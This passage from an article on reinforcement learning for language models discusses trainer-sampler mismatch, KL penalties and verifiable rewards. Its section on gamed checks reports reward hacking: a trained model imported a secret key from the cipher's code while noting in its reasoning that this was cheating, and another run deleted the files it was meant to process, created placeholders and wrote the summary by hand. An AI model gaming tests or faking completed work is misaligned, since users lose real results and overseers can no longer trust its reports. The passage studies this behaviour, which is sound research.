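| Sampler's probability | Trainer's probability | Ratio | Difference | Ratio between 0.5 and 2 | Difference up to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
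| 0.010 | 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.009 | Ignored | Kept |
| 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.12 | Kept | Ignored |
| 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.02 | Kept | Kept |

The rules can give opposite results because a limit on the ratio is tighter for rare tokens, while a limit on the difference is tighter for common ones. In Ivison and colleagues' runs, switching from ordinary GRPO to DPPO seemed to make the collapse less severe. Generating 32 responses per prompt instead of 8 also helped.

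Preventing the gap between the trainer and the sampler is better still. Ivison and colleagues computed the last layer of Qwen 3.5 at higher numerical precision, which greatly reduced the largest differences between the two. The older Qwen 3 did not show such large differences even without the change, though its training was also unstable. In *GLM-5*, the cause was a component that selects which earlier tokens the model attends to. Fast versions of this component could give different results on the same input, and performance fell drastically after a few training steps when they were used. Switching to a slower version that always gives the same result solved the problem.

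Low numerical precision in the sampler does not necessarily widen its gap with the trainer. Applied Compute, a company that has further trained the open model introduced in *Kimi K3* (2026), compared a 16-bit trainer with two samplers, one at 16 bits and one that stored part of the model at 4 bits. The KL divergence between trainer and sampler was about the same for both. The company suggests this is because only 47% of the parameters active for any one token were stored at 4 bits. A KL divergence in a training log can therefore measure the mismatch between trainer and sampler rather than the policy's distance from the reference policy.

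This helps explain the trade-off Ivison and colleagues found. They attribute the collapses partly to mismatches between trainer and sampler and partly to task length, since instability grew after about ten turns and did not appear in pilot runs with fewer than five. A KL penalty corrects neither cause. It can pull the policy back after a bad update, which would make a collapse milder, but it pulls just as hard against good updates.

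### Checks can be gamed too

Hu and colleagues argue that checking the final answer with a simple rule prevents reward hacking. That may be nearly true of mathematics problems with a single known answer. *DAPO* rewrote problems so that every answer was a whole number, which makes it hard for a program to misread a correct answer. Checks on open-ended computer work are much less reliable.

After publishing their first results, Ivison and colleagues had GPT 5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, review the 14,601 tasks they had generated for training. It judged that 76.4% had tests too weak to show that the task was complete, and that another 10.9% gave away the answer or the tests. Only 7.7% had no problems that it could find. These are one model's judgements, and a weak test does harm only if the policy exploits it. The trained model also improved on separate benchmarks, so it had learned more than how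 to pass bad tests. The researchers still had GPT 5.6 Sol repair most of the tasks, and they discarded 1,036 others.

They also checked whether their trained 9-billion-parameter model cheated on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and found two clear cases. In one, the task was to recover a secret key by attacking a cipher. The model imported the key from the cipher's code, described this in its reasoning as cheating, and submitted the result anyway. In the other, it accidentally deleted the financial documents it was supposed to process, created placeholder files with the same names, and wrote the summary by hand. The benchmark's checks gave both attempts zero. A weaker test might have accepted them, and during training that would have made such shortcuts more common.

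A small KL penalty would do little to discourage this shortcut. Importing a key takes one line of ordinary code. If the reference policy would take the shortcut in one attempt out of a hundred, always taking it adds 4.6 nats to the KL divergence. At $\beta=0.001$, the penalty is less than 0.005 points, while passing the test earns a full point. Better tests are a more promising remedy.

### What this means for learned reward models

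The recipes without a KL penalty show that reinforcement learning on language models can be stable without one. In RLHF, the penalty has served partly to keep training stable, but other methods can also do this, including clipping, training on fresh responses, and matching the trainer and sampler more closely.

However, none of these tools keeps the policy near text that a reward model can score reliably. A policy can exploit a reward model in small, stable steps, even when the trainer and sampler match exactly. But checking a final answer against the known solution works equally well whatever the style of the reasoning before it.

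Two mathematics experiments with 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 models illustrate the difference. Ackermann and colleagues trained their model against a language model judge, and without a penalty it lost almost all its accuracy on school-level problems, as described earlier. Hu and colleagues instead checked final answers against known solutions, and their model improved without a penalty, reaching 58.0% on MATH500, a harder set of problems. The runs also differed in other ways, but since both concerned mathematics, the subject alone does not make a zero coefficient safe.

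*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) discusses the success of *Open-Reasoner-Zero* and *DAPO* but still describes the penalty as a "last-resort hedge" in RLHF. The penalty limits the damage a faulty reward can do but doesn't fix the reward, so the paper favors improving the reward itself. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents the penalty as a typical part of RLHF.

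Many models now go through both kinds of training. After its reasoning stage, GLM-5 had a general stage covering writing, translation, role-playing and other tasks, with rewards from fixed rules, ordinary reward models and language models acting as evaluators. According to *GLM-5*, the evaluators are less prone to reward hacking than the reward models but give noisier scores. The fact that a coefficient of zero works for mathematics is therefore weak evidence that it would work for a stage like this one.
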